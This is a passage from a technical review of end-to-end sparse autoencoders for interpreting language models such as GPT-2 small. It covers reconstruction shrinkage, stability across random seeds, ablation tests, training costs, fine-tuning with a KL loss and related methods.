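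However, the first token is only part of the explanation. Braun and colleagues repeated the comparison after rescaling every activation to the same length, so that long activations no longer counted for more. The end-to-end SAEs explained much more of the variance than before, but the overall pattern was similar.

### Why the reconstructions shrink

The table gives the average length of the SAE's output as a fraction of the original activation's length, for the SAEs with similar cross-entropy increases.

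| Tokens | SAE | Before layer 2 | Before layer 6 | Before layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | Local | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | E2e | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| | E2e+downstream | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| All others | Local | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| | E2e | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| | E2e+downstream | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

An e2e SAE can shrink activations more than a local one can because GPT-2 small rescales the activation before each attention and MLP computation, a step called layer normalisation. If the SAE halves an activation, the next computation still receives a nearly identical input.

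The shrinkage does affect later layers. Suppose an activation has a length of 80 and the next layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 60. The sum has a length of 100 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the original activation. If the SAE shrinks the activation to 0.31 of its length and the layer still adds a vector of length 60, the similarity falls to 0.38. Later layers then receive too little of the old information relative to the new. Only two layers follow an SAE placed just before layer 10, so shrinkage there affects less of the computation, which may be why the e2e SAE shrinks its output most at that point.

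The end-to-end SAEs also reconstruct the direction of activations less accurately. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, which ignores length, between each activation and its reconstruction. Both kinds of end-to-end SAE scored significantly lower than the local SAE. The e2e+downstream SAE scored higher than the e2e SAE at layer 6 and lower at layer 10. The local SAE had an advantage in this test because it was trained to reconstruct these activations and used about twice as many features per token.

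### Do different random seeds give the same features?

Braun and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds and matched each feature with the most similar direction in the other dictionary. Local SAEs learned similar features in both runs, and so did e2e+downstream SAEs. The plain e2e SAEs learned quite different features in each run, even though their scores for sparsity and performance were similar. This suggests that more than one set of features can preserve the model's predictions.

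This is better evidence against the e2e SAE than its later-layer errors, because none of the losses rewards agreement between seeds. The e2e SAE also had the lowest L0 (the fewest active features per token), which should have made its features agree more across seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across seeds in SAEs with 64 active features per token, compared with almost none in SAEs with 256.

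The disagreement may arise partly because the end-to-end gradient has almost no component along directions that barely affect the predictions. Training therefore does little to change the part of a feature's random starting direction that lies along them. Two runs could then end with features that have similar effects but point in different directions.

At all three layers, the e2e features also had low average similarity to the closest local features. Some difference is expected, because end-to-end training is supposed to find different features. But a second seed gives yet another set, so a feature that appears only in an e2e dictionary may be an accident of the seed. The e2e+downstream features were much closer to the local ones, except for a separate group that resembled no local feature. This group might contain features that local training misses, but researchers would first have to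 check that it appears with other seeds.

The stability of the local and e2e+downstream SAEs on GPT-2 small may not extend to larger models or other SAE designs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder pattern and its direction both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other SAE. In a dictionary of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, compared with only 30% in a dictionary of 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty, the design that Braun and colleagues used, had more features in common.

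*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. For a ReLU SAE with similar sparsity, the figures were 81% and 0.3%, though it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Removing stable features from the reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

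Together, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise, but each run divided that region differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the plane but rarely found the same features within it.

Gerasimov and colleagues did not include end-to-end SAEs, but the same test would help to interpret the instability of these SAEs. If two e2e dictionaries trained with different seeds covered the same region, the seed might only determine how the SAE describes one computation. If they covered different regions, the two SAEs would be more likely to rely on different routes through the later layers.

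More training could also reduce the disagreement between seeds. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu found that the reconstruction loss in a small transformer levelled off after about 20 passes through the data, while the similarity between seeds kept rising for more than 1,000. The e2e SAE still improved when Braun and colleagues doubled its training data, so they may have compared seeds before its features had settled.

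Two features with similar directions can have different effects because they can fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this on vision models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its closest match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. Seed comparisons based on directions alone, including the one on GPT-2 small, may therefore overstate how similar two SAEs are.

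### What the e2e+downstream loss repairs

At layers well after the SAE, the e2e+downstream SAE's errors are very close to those of a local SAE, though it uses only about half as many features per token. The low errors are partly to be expected, since the SAE is trained to reduce them. The agreement between SAEs trained with different random seeds, which the training does not target, is stronger evidence that the model still computes its answer in the same way.

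Olah gives a reason to expect the penalty to work. If two sorting algorithms hold the same data in memory after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. Matching the activations after each layer similarly limits how much the model's computation can change.

Liu and Chen (2026) provide more direct evidence from a different kind of intervention in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but unusual activations could switch them on. Liu and Chen then used training to search for a direction in activation space that would change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she", just as end-to-end training searches for features that give the right output.

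With the three types of pathway that visibly pushed neurons outside their normal range, the hidden pathways produced most of the effect in 81–100% of the successful interventions on the "he" or "she" task. On GPT-2 small, a penalty for unnatural activations at later layers cut that share from nearly all to under 5%. But when the researchers barred training from using the directions that the model normally relies on, training still produced false routes despite the penalty.

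On the same task, the distance from natural activations at the edited layer did worse than chance at identifying the successes that depended on a hidden pathway. The reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, whether low or high, may therefore not be enough to tell whether the model is computing normally.

Liu and Chen also checked the original models, without any added pathways. In GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. So GPT-2 small may have few hidden pathways for an e2e SAE to use, though this check can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. Their method could be adapted to SAEs by inserting the SAE, holding every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary text, and measuring how much the predictions change.

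Some differences remain with the e2e+downstream loss. The SAE's output is still only 0.56 times as long as the original activation at layer 6, and 0.32 times as long at layer 10, where the penalty on later errors is 50 times weaker. The SAE also reconstructs the activations at its own layer poorly. Karvonen penalises this error too, which should make such differences smaller.

If the error is large at the SAE's own layer but much smaller one layer later, the layer in between must have added a different vector from the one it normally adds. This is fine if the layer usually erases the information that the SAE dropped and now has nothing to erase. But the layer might be filling in something that the SAE should have supplied, as in the earlier two-coordinate example of a shortcut. The loss compares only the totals after each layer, so it does not distinguish the two cases.

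Two models can also agree closely at every step but use different mechanisms. Olah trained a transcoder to copy a simple function that takes the absolute value of each input. When one input made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a special feature for it, although the original function handles that input like any other. The feature let the transcoder produce the correct output for this common input with less activity.

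### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

Another way to study what a model uses is to push its activations in different directions and measure how much its predictions change. Gurnee (2024) ran such a test on local SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream. The SAEs' reconstruction errors changed the predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same length, measured by KL divergence. This suggested that SAEs systematically lose information that the model needs.

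Lee and Heimersheim argue that the random errors were too weak a baseline. They pointed equally in all directions, unlike real activations. The earlier approximation for small errors shows why this matters. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much they vary in each direction, and let $\mathrm{tr}$ be the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Errors with an average squared length of $\epsilon^2$ give on average

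$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{768}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_{\text{matched}} \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the matched errors have the same pattern of variation as the activations. The random baseline averages the model's sensitivity over all directions equally, while the matched one gives more weight to directions with more variance. With only two directions, variances of 9 and 1 and sensitivities of 3 and 1, the averages are 2 and 2.8. The matched errors do more damage whenever the model tends to be more sensitive to the directions that vary most.

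Lee and Heimersheim built their baseline by drawing two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, then subtracting one from the other. Earlier work had moved each activation towards another, which also subtracts the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that this subtraction accounted for much of the effect. As a check, they also used the difference between two real activations and got almost the same results.

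Over about 2 million tokens, the SAE errors generally had effects close to those of the new baseline, which uses errors of the same length that have the activations' natural pattern but aren't chosen to preserve what the model needs. At layer 6 the effects were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values, but at other layers a gap sometimes remained. A local SAE's errors at layer 6 are therefore neither especially destructive nor especially safe.

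By contrast, when Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along the errors of the end-to-end SAEs, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. If the errors lay entirely in directions that the model ignores, pushing further should have made little difference. Shrinkage could produce this pattern, because layer normalisation cancels the change in an activation's length as it moves towards zero, but not the reversal of its direction once it passes zero.

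### Pushing along inactive features

Lee and Heimersheim also tested the features themselves before layer 6. For each text, they picked a random feature that was alive but not active anywhere in that text and added its direction to the activation at every token. They increased the length of the added vector from 0 to 101 and recorded the average KL divergence.

Lee and Heimersheim compared a local SAE with an L0 of 30.9, an e2e SAE with an L0 of 27.5 and an e2e+downstream SAE with an L0 of 31.4. All three kinds of features had more effect than random directions. The local features had a stronger effect than the e2e+downstream ones at short lengths, but the gap narrowed as the length increased. Lee and Heimersheim had expected features trained on the predictions to influence the predictions most, so the weak effect of the e2e features surprised them. They attributed this weak effect to isotropy.

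The researchers caution that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs explain more performance with the same number of active features. Matching performance instead would probably help the end-to-end SAEs, because the local SAE would then need an L0 of about 69, and features from SAEs with a higher L0 had weaker effects in all three methods.

The test may also understate the normal effect of e2e features, because it uses them under different conditions from training. During training, the features add up to an output about 0.31 times as long as the original activation, and layer normalisation then magnifies each of them roughly threefold. Lee and Heimersheim added them to activations of the original length, where a feature of the same strength makes up a much smaller share of the total.

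Even with these problems solved, pushing along an inactive feature would show only that the direction can influence the model. A feature's functional importance also depends on when it is active and how strongly. A feature for full stops in recipes might strongly affect the next word in a recipe and do almost nothing in a legal contract. A direction might also disrupt every prediction when someone forces it on but never occur in ordinary text. The finding is a reason to doubt that pushing along e2e features has unusually large effects, but it provides little evidence about whether those features explain the model's normal behaviour.

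### Removing active features

Removing a feature where it is active comes closer to testing its functional importance. In a preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Lindsey zeroed or doubled active features in a four-layer transformer. These changes generally affected the model more than others of the same size.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE family, removing such a feature lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing a comparable feature did. In late layers the removal mostly changed the output directly, while in early layers it mostly disrupted the layers that followed.

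The effects also depended on the SAE. After removing a feature, Cho and colleagues checked whether the word stayed near its old rank among the model's candidates at that layer. It did for 96–98% of features in one family of SAEs, which suggests that other information made up for the loss. In another family, on the Gemma-2 models, it did for only 62–71%. The models differed too, but comparisons within a single model suggested that the gap came from how the SAEs were trained. Results for local SAEs therefore can't replace tests of end-to-end ones.

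A feature can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in GPT-2 small that help the model choose the right name to complete a sentence. Removing one lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.67 logits on average, but the model still got 98% of prompts right with fifteen removed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) studied other tasks and SAEs, and found that removing selected features lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

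To test whether the original model uses a feature found by an e2e SAE, one could subtract the feature from the model's original activation, without inserting the SAE's output, and see whether the prediction changes in the same way as when the feature is removed from the SAE's output. If it does, the original model probably uses that direction too; otherwise, the feature may matter only when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. Removing the feature from the SAE's output would be a weak test on its own, because the sparsity penalty switches off features that don't help to preserve the predictions, so the remaining ones should matter there almost by construction.

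## Can cheaper or different training give the same gains?

Researchers can get about the same cross-entropy with less compute by training a local SAE in the usual way and using the model's predictions only at the very end of training, rather than throughout, except when the SAE is very sparse. It is less clear whether this method finds the same features.

### What end-to-end training costs

Braun and colleagues report how long each SAE took to train on GPT-2 small with one NVIDIA A100 graphics processor.

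| Position | Local | E2e | E2e+downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | 3 h 45 min | 12 h 24 min | 12 h 30 min |
| Before layer 6 | 4 h 45 min | 11 h 20 min | 11 h 24 min |
| Before layer 10 | 5 h 19 min | 10 h 12 min | 10 h 20 min |

Training an e2e SAE takes 3.3 times as long as training a local one when the SAE is placed before layer 2, but only 1.9 times as long before layer 10. Local training runs the model only as far as the SAE, so it takes longer when the SAE is placed later. End-to-end training also runs the layers after the SAE a second time, using the SAE's output, and computes gradients through them. This takes less time when fewer layers remain. Matching the later activations adds only a few minutes, because the second run already computes them.

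The gap in computation is wider when several local SAEs can share stored activations. Karvonen estimates that end-to-end training can then take up to 48 times as much computation as local training, not counting the training of the SAEs themselves.

This estimate is an upper limit. If running the whole model on one token takes one unit of compute, the estimate counts four units for end-to-end training and half a unit for collecting middle-layer activations, which six local SAEs share. But in end-to-end training, the second run of the model can start at the SAE, and the gradient has to pass back only through the later layers, whose weights are frozen and need no gradients. Counting only the necessary work gives about two units for end-to-end training, which halves the ratio from 48 to 24.

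Both methods also use compute to train the SAE, which narrows the gap further. For GPT-2 small, this takes roughly 1.7 units per token, estimated from the sizes of the SAE and the model. One SAE at the middle layer then takes about 2.2 units with local training and 3.7 to 5.7 with end-to-end training, a ratio of 1.7 to 2.6. The measured ratio before layer 6 was 2.4. If training the SAE took only 0.1 units, as it might with a much larger model, and six SAEs shared their activations, the ratio would be between 11 and 22.

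Braun and colleagues suggest several ways to save time, including using smaller dictionaries, training on less data and training SAEs at several layers at once. They also suggest starting end-to-end training from a finished local SAE, which is close to what Karvonen did.

### Fine-tuning a local SAE

Karvonen first trains the SAE on squared error alone. For the last 25 million tokens, the loss changes to

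$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}$$

plus the sparsity penalty, if the SAE has one. Each step of this second phase runs the frozen model twice, as in end-to-end training, and recalculates $\alpha$ from that batch's MSE and KL divergence.

If a batch has an MSE of 100 and a KL divergence of 0.2, $\alpha$ is 500 and each term contributes 50. The total is 100, the same as the MSE alone, so a sparsity penalty chosen for the first phase keeps its relative weight in the second.

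Training must treat $\alpha$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$ would just be another copy of the MSE, and the KL divergence would have no influence. With $\alpha$ fixed, the gradient is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\nabla \mathrm{MSE} + \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{KL}}\,\nabla \mathrm{KL}\Big) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{2}\,\big(\nabla \ln \mathrm{MSE} + \nabla \ln \mathrm{KL}\big)$$

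A 1% cut in the KL divergence is therefore worth as much as a 1% cut in the MSE, whatever the scale of each.

This fine-tuning removes 20–50% of the rise in cross-entropy that the SAE causes. Karvonen trained TopK SAEs on 500 million tokens, applying the combined loss either to every token or only to the last 25 million. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, the fine-tuned SAEs matched or beat those trained with the combined loss throughout at 40, 80 and 160 active features per token, and took about half the time to train. On Pythia-160M, with 80 active features, they were slightly better. Karvonen expects the time saved to exceed 90% when the model is larger or several SAEs share activations.

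The short version did worse at 20 active features, where it had not finished converging. More tokens or a different learning rate might fix this. But the exception matters because such sparse SAEs leave out the most information, so it is most important that they keep the right information.

Karvonen's comparison leaves open whether fine-tuning can match the two methods of Braun and colleagues, because the long version also penalises squared error at the SAE's own layer, which neither of their losses does. The experiment therefore shows that a short run of the combined training can replace a long one. It may understate how well the long version can perform, since Karvonen did not retune the learning rate for it and each batch contained a single text.

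Some evidence suggests that the extra term barely worsens the loss on new text. When Karvonen fine-tuned a local SAE on the KL divergence alone, this loss was almost the same as with the combined training loss, and the reconstructions were much worse. But this SAE had already learned its features from squared error, so the test doesn't show how the term affects an SAE trained from scratch.

### Adapting the model to the SAE

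Chen and colleagues fit the model to a finished SAE by adding small matrices to it, a form of low-rank adaptation. Each frozen weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + AB$, where $A$ has $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows. If $W$ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, while an update of rank 64 has 128,000 and can change the matrix's output in only 64 directions.

They tested this on Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma-2 models. After 15 million tokens of training, adaptation had removed 30–55% of the rise in cross-entropy, leaving 0.01–0.17 nats. The improvement was larger for sparser SAEs and for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, perhaps because these had more to correct.

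Chen and colleagues also measured how many hours each method took to reach a given cross-entropy. Their e2e SAEs used the KL divergence alone, as in Braun and colleagues' first method, and all the SAEs had 64 active features per token.

| Model | Cross-entropy reached | Local SAE | E2e SAE | Local SAE, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 59 h | 37 h | 12 h |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | never | 243 h | 12 h |
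| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | never | 96 h | 9 h |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | never | 156 h | 70 h |

In the first row, the e2e SAE took less time than the local one because it needed far fewer steps, even though each step took longer. Comparing times for the same number of tokens, as in the GPT-2 table, can therefore make end-to-end training look less efficient than it is.

Adapting the model was faster still, but it did not always reach as low a loss. On Llama, the e2e SAE eventually reached 2.67 and the adapted model 2.70. On Gemma, the e2e SAE reached 2.57 and the adapted model 2.55. The e2e SAEs were apparently still improving after more than a week of training, and Chen and colleagues had not tuned the learning rate for them.

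Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. The later activations also moved slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapted model does not seem to compute its predictions in a different way. However, cross-entropy rose on 37% of tokens.

Adaptation helps most when researchers insert several SAEs at once. It lowered the cross-entropy from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. This could make it much easier to trace how features at one layer affect features at another, but the connections would be those in the adapted model, not the original.

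With a single SAE, there is less reason to adapt the model. Karvonen found that fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

### One shared error?

Karvonen also tried adding a small trainable layer after the finished SAE. This gave about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the SAE itself. When the SAE had already been fine-tuned, the extra layer gave almost no further gain. Karvonen concludes that training on squared error leaves a common error that several methods can easily correct.

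Low-rank updates to the SAE's own weights provide the strongest evidence that the correction is simple. A rank-2 update gave more than half the gain from full fine-tuning. It can move the dictionary's 65,000 directions only within a single plane of activation space, so it can't replace the features with unrelated ones.

It is tempting to identify this error with the one in the earlier example, where a local SAE kept direction A and neglected direction B. But that can't explain why a layer added after the SAE helps, because such a layer leaves the feature strengths as they are. Suppose the strengths $c$ are fixed, the decoder $D$ can be any matrix, and the sensitivity matrix $M$ is the same for every token. Leaving out the constant offset, the decoder with the lowest approximate KL divergence satisfies

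$$M\,\big(\mathbb{E}(a c^\top) - D\,\mathbb{E}(c c^\top)\big) = 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The decoder with the lowest MSE makes the expression in the large brackets zero, so it satisfies this equation for every $M$. Under these assumptions, a well-trained local SAE already has the best decoder for its features, and an extra linear layer could not improve it. The real gain must come from something the assumptions leave out. The model's sensitivity may vary from token to token, the errors may be too large for the approximation, or the local SAE's decoder may not have finished training.

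The methods may also make different corrections, despite their overlap. Fine-tuning can restore a signal that the SAE had lost, whereas an adapted layer can learn to work without it. After either change, the other method has little left to improve.

If a small correction is enough, local SAEs may already have had nearly the right features. The large advantage of end-to-end training on GPT-2 small might then be partly due to the L1 penalty, which put the local SAEs there at a disadvantage. Alternatively, two dictionaries may reach the same cross-entropy with different features. Karvonen raises this possibility because the SAEs trained on the combined loss throughout had similar cross-entropy to the fine-tuned ones but scored lower on several tests of usefulness.

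Paulo and Belrose found that even changing the random seed can produce many different features. They conclude that an SAE's features are a practical way to divide up activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. If so, both explanations can be right, since many dictionaries may preserve the predictions well and the local one may be among them.

Fine-tuning probably changes the dictionary only a little. Karvonen compared the weights before and after, and in three of four SAEs the feature directions changed more than the encoder's patterns, which determine when each feature is active. This helps someone who has already labelled a local SAE's features and wants them to explain more of the model's performance, but it also gives less reason to expect a short fine-tune to find features that local training misses. Matching features across local, fine-tuned and e2e SAEs would show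 how much they differ.

### When KL training makes cross-entropy worse

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, describe an SAE that improves the model's predictions until they fine-tune it on the KL divergence. Their SAE does not belong to one layer. For each token, they score the activation $h_l$ at each of nine layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by

$$s_l = h_l \cdot \nabla_{h_l} \ln p(\text{next token})$$

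The method scores each layer by estimating how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if that layer's activation were zero. It selects the layer with the highest score and trains a single TopK SAE to reconstruct the selected activations.

With 64 active features, inserting this SAE lowered the model's cross-entropy by 0.20. Zeng and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained only the decoder, on squared error plus the KL divergence. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98. These figures are too large to be nats per token, but if they are totals for 512-token texts, they correspond to about 0.97 and 0.19 nats per token. Cross-entropy rose to 0.07 above the original model's.

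Zeng and colleagues argue that their SAE improves predictions by removing unhelpful parts of the activation, and that their choice of layers makes this possible. To support this, they split the SAE's error into a part along the gradient of the log-probability and a part perpendicular to it. Adding the perpendicular part back raised cross-entropy by 0.33. They treat the fine-tuning result as further evidence that the choice of layers is responsible.

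The fine-tuning result is weak evidence for this. The KL divergence penalises every departure from the original predictions, including improvements, so training on it should remove an improvement whatever its cause. The model also had a loss of roughly 4 on this text, which left plenty of room for improvement. The improvement was about the same when Zeng and colleagues chose layers by the model's own top prediction instead of the real next token, which suggests that it doesn't come from giving the answer away.

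The experiment shows that the choice between cross-entropy and KL divergence can matter a great deal. Fine-tuning made this SAE worse by cross-entropy but much better at capturing what the original model does. Fine-tuning the decoder alone was enough to remove 80% of the KL divergence.

### Using gradients to choose features

Olmo and colleagues take the model's output into account when choosing which features are active, but do not change the reconstruction loss. They had found that the size of a change to an activation is a poor predictor of its effect on the model's loss. Two changes of equal size could differ in effect by a factor of a thousand, depending on their direction.

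Where a TopK SAE ranks features by their strengths $z_i$, a gradient SAE, or g-SAE, keeps the $K$ features with the largest values of

$$z_i \,\big(1 + \beta\, \lvert d_i \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L} \rvert\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of the model's cross-entropy with respect to the activation. Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 100,000 because the gradients are tiny. In their g-SAE, $\lvert d_i \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L} \rvert$ averaged about 0.000025. At that average, a feature's score is 3.5 times its strength. A feature with strength 1 and twice the average scores 6, so it ranks above a feature with strength 3 and a fifth of the average, which scores 4.5.

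The chosen features keep their ordinary strengths in the reconstruction. But training updates only those features, so the dictionary should gradually shift towards directions that affect the predictions.

At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised cross-entropy slightly less. In g-SAEs with an L0 of 32, 34% of features were dead, fewer than with TopK but more than with end-to-end training. Olmo and colleagues pushed activations along single features and measured the probability of the tokens each feature points towards. On average, this probability rose over five times as much for g-SAE features as for TopK features. The strongest features in the two SAEs had similar effects, and the averages differed mainly because the g-SAE had fewer features with no effect.

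Training a g-SAE requires the gradient at the original activation, but not a second run of the model with the SAE inserted. On GPT-2 models, Olmo and colleagues saw no significant increase in compute over TopK. They had found that putting gradients into the loss itself tended to be unstable and compute-intensive.

The disadvantage is that a g-SAE needs the gradient every time someone uses it, even after training. This gradient depends on the next token, so the choice of features could carry information about that token. While a model is generating text, the next token does not exist yet, but one could use the model's top prediction instead, as Zeng and colleagues did in their test.

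A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. Olmo and colleagues warn that a model may be barely sensitive to small changes around an activation but very sensitive to larger ones. If the errors in *ScopeSAE* were small, the part at right angles to the gradient should have had almost no effect, but it changed cross-entropy by 0.33.

The similarly named GradSAE, from *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), uses gradients to find the most influential features in an existing SAE, not to train a new one.

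### A loss that rewards causal effects

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) found features that matched real concepts but had no effect on the model. They trained two-layer transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and simple English sentences. In the arithmetic model, one feature was active exactly when the text needed one more expression to be complete. When they set this feature to a large positive value, zero or a large negative value, the model still wrote the right number of expressions in all four examples they show. A feature for adjectives in the English model had no visible effect either.

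They responded by adding a causal loss to the usual reconstruction and sparsity terms. Let $g(c)$ be the logits that the model produces when the SAE's feature strengths are $c$. For a token with strengths $c_1$, they find the token in the same text with the most similar strengths, $c_2$. They then draw a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and penalise the squared difference between

$$g\big(\lambda c_1 + (1-\lambda) c_2\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \lambda\, g(c_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(c_2)$$

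Moving the features halfway from one token to the other should therefore move the logits halfway too.

Unlike the end-to-end loss, this loss doesn't compare the predictions with the original model's. It would be zero if the logits didn't depend on the features at all, so only the reconstruction term ties the SAE to what the model does.

The English model's SAEs trained with the causal loss had features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs with predictable effects. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, and strengthening the adjective feature made nouns more common. But once the effect was large, many sentences became ungrammatical. The method found no such features in the bracket or arithmetic models.

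Menon and colleagues attribute this pattern to the loss, which is lowest when the logits depend linearly on the features. Attention is further from linear than the MLP, so the SAE favours features that act through the MLP. In this grammar, an adjective, verb or adverb determines by itself what can follow. What can follow a noun depends on whether it is the subject or the object, which the model has to determine by using attention to earlier words. Keeping count of brackets or unfinished expressions also relies on attention.

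The KL divergence is not biased toward linear effects in this way. Menon and colleagues did not train SAEs on it, but their models would be good for testing whether doing so produces features with real effects, because the models are small and the rules of each language are known.

### Decomposing the weights

Two of the four researchers who introduced end-to-end SAEs, Braun and Sharkey, have since worked on decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, 2025) argue that SAEs make large reconstruction errors, don't settle on a single set of basic units and leave it unclear how the weights turn one set of features into the next. Their method splits the weights into simple parts that add up to the original weights, and trains the parts so that each input needs only a few of them to reproduce the model's output.

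This first version worked on toy models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a more scalable method with the same aims, and Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed the four-layer language model described earlier. The decomposition used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 were needed on each token.

This training is also end to end, because it uses the KL divergence of the final predictions, but it leaves less room for shortcuts. The predictions have to stay close to the original model's even when training switches the unneeded parts partly back on, either at random or in combinations chosen to do the most damage. This protection is incomplete. The KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps. The method also takes a lot of compute, which *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*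 (2026) reduces by recovering only the parts that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

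## Are end-to-end features interpretable and useful?

On GPT-2 small, features from e2e+downstream SAEs are about as easy to describe as those from local SAEs. The evidence on usefulness is mixed. In one study, end-to-end SAEs steered models more efficiently than SAEs trained for reconstruction, but in another, training partly on the model's predictions made TopK SAEs worse at changing one fact without disturbing others.

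### Automated interpretability scores

Braun and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo five of the texts that most strongly activated a feature and asked it to explain the feature. GPT-3.5 Turbo then used the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 20 texts that strongly activated it. The explanation scored higher when the predictions were closer to the actual activations.

They scored about 200 random features from each dictionary. The table gives the e2e+downstream SAE's average score minus the local SAE's, with 95% confidence intervals.

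| Position | SAEs with similar L0 | SAEs with similar cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 2 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.04) | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Before layer 6 | −0.01 (−0.07 to 0.05) | 0.10 (0.05 to 0.16) |
| Before layer 10 | 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | 0.02 (−0.03 to 0.08) |

At similar L0, the test found no difference between the two kinds of SAE. But the intervals are wide, so the test can't rule out a loss of up to 0.07 at layers 2 and 6.

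At similar cross-entropy, the e2e+downstream features scored higher than the local features at layers 2 and 6. One possible reason is that the local SAEs needed about twice as many active features to reach the same performance. At layer 6, both comparisons used the same e2e+downstream SAE, so the difference in scores changed from −0.01 to 0.10 because the local SAE scored about 0.11 lower with an L0 of 69.4 than with an L0 of 42.8. But at layer 10 the local score hardly changed when L0 rose from 74.9 to 162.7, so using more features doesn't always make them harder to describe.

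Braun and colleagues did not score the interpretability of plain e2e SAEs, whose features differ from one random seed to the next. Their claim that end-to-end training does not reduce interpretability is therefore based on e2e+downstream SAEs.

### What the scores cannot show

The test used only text that strongly activates a feature, and a description that fits this text may fit weaker activations poorly. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference for sparse features that describe how reasoning training changed a model's MLPs. The features' descriptions scored 0.82–0.84 on the strongest examples but 0.69–0.73 on examples drawn evenly from all activations, where guessing would score 0.5. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) similarly found that single neurons were about as interpretable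 as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but clearly less so across their full range.

A more basic limit is that the scores depend only on when a feature fires. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, showed this by shuffling the directions of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each feature fired on the same text as before but added another feature's direction to the output. The automated interpretability score was 0.790 both before and after. Chanin's scoring procedure differed from that of Braun and colleagues, but neither procedure uses the directions, so neither can test whether end-to-end training achieves its main aim of finding directions that matter to the model.

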